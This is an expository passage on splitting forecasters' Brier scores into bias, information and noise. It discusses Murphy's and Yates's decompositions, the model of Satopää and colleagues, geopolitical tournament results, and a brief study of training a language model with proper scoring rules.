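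These scores do not explain why the elite forecasters did better. These forecasters may have known more, been less inclined to expect dramatic change, or been less erratic. An agency would respond differently to each explanation. It might buy better sources, warn analysts about a common mistake, or average several analysts' opinions. Murphy's terms narrow the choice only a little. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training, teaming and tracking all improved both calibration and resolution, but either better knowledge or less erratic judgment could have produced both improvements.

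### Two tosses of a coin

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the three possibilities with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. The base rate is 0.25. A forecaster who has seen only the first toss says 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts vary only because the forecaster has partial information.

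A biased forecaster sees the same toss but believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and says 0 or 0.6. A noisy forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one, mistakes the unrelated toss for the second, and says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. Murphy's decomposition, with an uncertainty of 0.1875 in each case, gives:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
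| Partial information only | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Partial information and bias | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.130 |
| Partial information and noise | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.250 |

The bias slightly worsens reliability and leaves resolution unchanged. The noise does much more damage. Two heads follow only half of the forecasts of 1 and a sixth of the forecasts of 0. The noise also removes two-thirds of the resolution, because the forecaster now sometimes says 0 when the first toss was heads and the chance of two heads was one half.

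### A hidden variable behind each event

For real events, Satopää and colleagues assume a hidden variable z, the sum of all past and future developments that make the event more or less likely. z is normally distributed with variance 1, and the event happens if z is above zero. The mean of z, h, sets the base rate, so h = −0.84 gives a base rate of 20%.

The forecaster has an impression x of the situation, also normally distributed, which draws on some relevant developments and some irrelevant ones. The three components are

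- bias μ = (mean of x) − (mean of z)
- information γ = covariance of x and z
- noise δ = (variance of x) − (covariance of x and z)

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. Noise is zero or more, and bias can have either sign. The forecaster is unaware of the bias and the noise and takes x at face value, which leaves 1 − γ as the remaining variance of z. The forecast is therefore

f = Φ(x/√(1 − γ))

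where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y.

The four numbers h, μ, γ and δ fix the whole joint distribution. The normal distribution of x gives p(f). To get p(o|f), write k = γ/(γ + δ) for the share of the variation in x that is related to the event. The standard formula for two normal variables then gives the calibration function

c(f) = Φ([h + k(x − h − μ)]/√(1 − kγ))

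where x is the impression that leads to the forecast f. Unlike Murphy and Wilks's line, this curve always stays between 0 and 1.

Changing the bias moves the whole curve up or down. Recalibration can undo this completely, so bias affects reliability but not resolution. More noise makes k smaller and the curve flatter, so high forecasts are too high and low ones too low. It also reduces kγ, the information that remains after ideal recalibration. Resolution depends only on kγ and the base rate, so more information improves it. Noise worsens both Murphy's reliability term and his resolution term.

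The table applies the formulas to the published estimates for untrained individuals and elite teams, with h = −0.84. Each of the three middle rows replaces one of the untrained forecasters' components with the elite teams' value. The uncertainty term is 0.160 in every row.

| Forecasters | Mean forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals (μ = 0.36, γ = 0.32, δ = 1.02) | 0.37 | 0.091 | 0.006 | 0.245 |
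| with the elite bias | 0.26 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.204 |
| with the elite information | 0.37 | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.229 |
| with the elite noise | 0.34 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.185 |
| Elite teams (μ = −0.09, γ = 0.60, δ = 0.28) | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.130 |

Reducing noise gives the largest improvement, and 87% of that improvement is in reliability. Much of the noise in the model is therefore what a meteorologist would call overconfidence, and a user with a record of past forecasts could correct that part. Reliability accounts for nearly three-quarters of the whole gap between the two groups.

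Noise also pulls the average forecast toward 0.5, which raises it for a rare event. Even with no bias, the untrained forecasters' noise would raise their mean forecast to 0.28 for an event with a base rate of 0.20. Bias in this model is therefore not the same as the difference between the mean forecast and the base rate.

Separating information from noise requires assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, and their forecasts would look exactly like those of unbiased, noise-free forecasters with information kγ. Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to remove any bias or noise they know about.

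### Where the gains came from

Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which gives bias a consistent meaning. They took each person's latest forecast as of 30 days before the question resolved and compared two groups at a time on the same questions.

Such a comparison has ten parameters: h, three components for each group, and three covariances that measure how similar different forecasters' impressions are within each group and between the groups. Satopää and colleagues gave all values equal prior probability and drew sets of parameters from the posterior, much as Siegert and colleagues did for the winter oscillation.

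Dividing the improvement among the components requires a further choice, because the effect of one depends on the others. For example, a group with no information and so much noise that it forecasts 0 or 1 at random has a Brier score of 0.5, which falls to 0 if the group becomes perfect. If the group gains the information first, its score does not change, and removing the noise then accounts for the whole 0.5. If the noise is removed first, each step lowers the score by 0.25. Satopää and colleagues average each component's contribution over all possible orders, a rule from game theory known as the Shapley value. In this example, the rule attributes 0.375 of the improvement to removing noise and 0.125 to gaining information.

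Their results for the tournament are below, with each component's share of the gain that the model estimates.

| Comparison | Questions | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 191 | 0.21 to 0.19 | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 87 | 0.18 to 0.16 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Teaming, untrained | 87 | 0.22 to 0.18 | 26% | 14% | 59% |
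| Teaming, trained | 191 | 0.19 to 0.14 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Elite teams against trained teams | 140 | 0.14 to 0.08 | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Elite teams against untrained individuals | 140 | 0.19 to 0.08 | 32% | 17% | 50% |

The posterior probability that noise fell was practically 1 in all six comparisons. The training result is the most surprising, because the training's designers wanted to remove biases such as base-rate neglect. Satopää and colleagues suggest that the training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. For example, a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, while 0.9 means only 9 to 1.

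The elite teams' low noise is partly a result of how the project chose their members, since an erratic forecaster was unlikely to finish in the top 2%. In the model, lower bias accounts for about 30% of these teams' gain, but the probability that they were less biased was only 73% when compared with trained teams and 90% when compared with untrained individuals.

If noise is the main problem, averaging forecasts should help, because independent errors cancel. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the model to methods of combining tournament forecasts. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

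In the last ten days before questions resolved, the elite teams became more biased than ordinary trained teams, as their average forecasts fell below the base rate. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some members were trying to finish first. Although the Brier score is proper, a contest for first place may reward forecasts that are more extreme than the forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster who believes 0.05 and reports 0.005 raises the expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0495, but scores slightly better on the 95% of such questions where the event does not happen. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because about 1% of the events to which the elite teams gave an average probability below 0.05 five days before resolution went on to happen, which is compatible with honest forecasts.

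The pattern was different for a language model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved news questions, rewarding each copy with a different proper score. They collected five forecasts from each copy on each of 965 other questions. The Brier score was 0.186 before training and between 0.165 and 0.173 after it, and lower bias accounted for more than half of the estimated gain under all five rewards. The copies trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores had almost the same Brier score, 0.1653 and 0.1648. Relative to the untrained model's score, the log-trained copy gained 6.1% from less bias, 1.3% from more information and 2.6% from less noise. The Brier-trained copy gained 5.8%, 3.7% and 0.4%. Repeating both training runs with three random seeds reversed the order of their average Brier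 scores but preserved the difference in information and noise.

### Splitting the score without a model

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, had already tried to separate useful from useless variation in forecasts, using only averages. With m and s² for the mean and variance of the forecasts, q for the base rate and u for q(1 − q), his decomposition is

Brier score = u + (m − q)² + s² − 2 × (covariance of f and o)

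The covariance equals u times the gap between the mean forecast before events and the mean forecast before non-events. Yates then splits s² into the smallest variance that could produce this gap and an excess. The smallest variance is u times the gap squared. He interprets the excess as a response to things unrelated to the event.

He tried this on 38 volunteers who each forecast 20 college basketball games, of which the home team won 13. The best forecaster had a Brier score of 0.176, the one just below the median 0.243 and the worst 0.369. The best forecaster had more excess variance than the one just below the median (0.033 against 0.005), but also a much higher covariance between forecasts and outcomes (0.064 against 0.006). The forecaster just below the median stayed close to one number and barely distinguished home wins from losses. On average, the volunteers' forecasts varied about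 ten times as much as their covariance required.

However, excess variance overstates noise. The coin forecaster who has seen only the first toss has no noise, but 0.042 of the forecasts' variance of 0.0625 is excess by Yates's definition. A forecaster reaches the minimum variance only by giving one number before every event and another before every non-event, which takes perfect foresight. Satopää and colleagues subtract the whole covariance from the variance for their hidden variables, and the same subtraction gives zero for this forecaster.

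The tournament raised other difficulties because groups updated their forecasts daily, questions stayed open for different lengths of time, and some had up to five possible answers. The official score averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so that questions open for longer did not count more. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, showed that the decompositions of Murphy and Yates still sum to the score if the forecasts are weighted to match this averaging. In a set of J questions, each daily forecast on a question open for n days has weight 1/(Jn).

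They add imaginary answers, each with a forecast and an outcome of zero, so that every question has the same number of answers. They also shuffle the answers within each question at random many times and average the results, because "answer A" to a question about an election is unrelated to "answer A" to a question about a stock price. They applied this method to four forecasting systems that had each made 8,968 daily forecasts on 76 questions. The scores add up the squared errors for all the answers, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice the usual Brier score.

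| System | Tournament score | Miscalibration (reliability) | Resolution | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.205 |

System 1 had the worst score but the best resolution, so after recalibration it might have come first.

Shuffling the answers hides the bias that Satopää and colleagues measure. Suppose a forecaster gives changes a probability of 0.3 and they happen 20% of the time. After shuffling, half of these forecasts become probabilities of 0.7 for "no change", which is right 80% of the time. The average forecast for a yes-or-no question is now 0.5, the same as the artificial base rate, and the habit of expecting too much change looks like excessive caution. Merkle and Hartman mention the option of coding the answers by the status quo, but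 it does not work for questions about quantities.

Satopää and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as an advantage of their model over earlier decompositions. Siegert had already published standard errors for Murphy's terms in 2013, but not a way to compare two groups on shared questions. Merkle and Hartman's intervals come from reshuffling the answers to the same 76 questions, so they leave out the larger uncertainty about how the systems would do on other questions.

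### Testing the assumptions

The model, which assumes a normal distribution, fits the published scores poorly. It implies Brier scores of 0.245 for the untrained individuals and 0.130 for the elite teams, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. Even perfect recalibration would lower the modelled elite score only to 0.123. If about a fifth of the questions ended in change, as the model estimates, the elite forecasts must have had at least about twice the resolution that the model gives them. The elite teams' actual score was 58% lower than the untrained individuals' score, compared with 47% lower in the model, so the shares in the table apply only to the modelled improvement.

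One possible reason is how Satopää and colleagues treated certainty. They changed forecasts of exactly 0 to 0.0001 because the model cannot represent an impression of minus infinity. On the normal scale, 0.01 and 0.0001 are farther apart than 0.5 and 0.9, although they have nearly the same Brier score if the event does not happen. People who entered 0 where others entered 1% may therefore look very noisy. In simulations with heavier-tailed distributions, the method still recovered the true components reasonably well, but Satopää and colleagues noted in an earlier draft that this held only if the tails were not very heavy.

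Other tests were more favorable. The model predicted new tournament data better than versions without bias or without noise, though this is a modest achievement because those versions are simplifications of it. In a small experiment, people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The researchers gave some participants more rounds to study and altered some of the moves for others, either at random or always in the same direction. The model's estimates reflected all three changes.

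The model also cannot represent underconfident forecasters. Since noise cannot be negative, the calibration curve on the normal scale is never steeper than the diagonal. The model could not fit outlooks like those for warm seasons in 1995–98, where the slope was about 2.

The model treats every question as a draw from one distribution, which is hard to defend when the questions cover bond yields, civil wars and Arctic sea ice. Satopää and colleagues answer that all the questions concern changes to the status quo, and that the same parameters can produce both easy and hard questions. But if some kinds of change are much more common than others, a forecaster who knows only those base rates will appear to have information about particular events, as in Hamill and Juras's example of two islands.

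They also tested whether questions were independent by correlating people's forecasts on one event with their forecasts on another. The average correlation was 0.12, and 97% of the correlations were in the range where simulations had shown the method to be safe. These correlations measure whether the same people tend to give high probabilities on different questions, but they cannot show whether the outcomes were linked, because each event had only one outcome.

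Using one forecast per person and question avoids counting daily repeats as new evidence, but forecasters cannot tell when 30 days remain because a question closes early if the event happens. An event within 30 days of the question opening leaves no 30-day forecast to score, so the sample may contain too few sudden changes.

Dozens of forecasts on one question share one outcome. The model accounts for this through the covariances between forecasters, and the resulting intervals are wide. With 191 questions, the interval for the base rate of change runs from 14% to 24%. Differences between groups are more certain because both groups faced the same events. For individuals, training reduced noise by 0.21, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.29.

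The component estimates depend heavily on the set of questions. The estimated information of untrained individuals was 0.34 on 191 questions, 0.32 on 140 and 0.21 on 87. The drop from 0.34 to 0.21 is larger than the estimated effect of working in a team on those 87 questions, which was 0.10.
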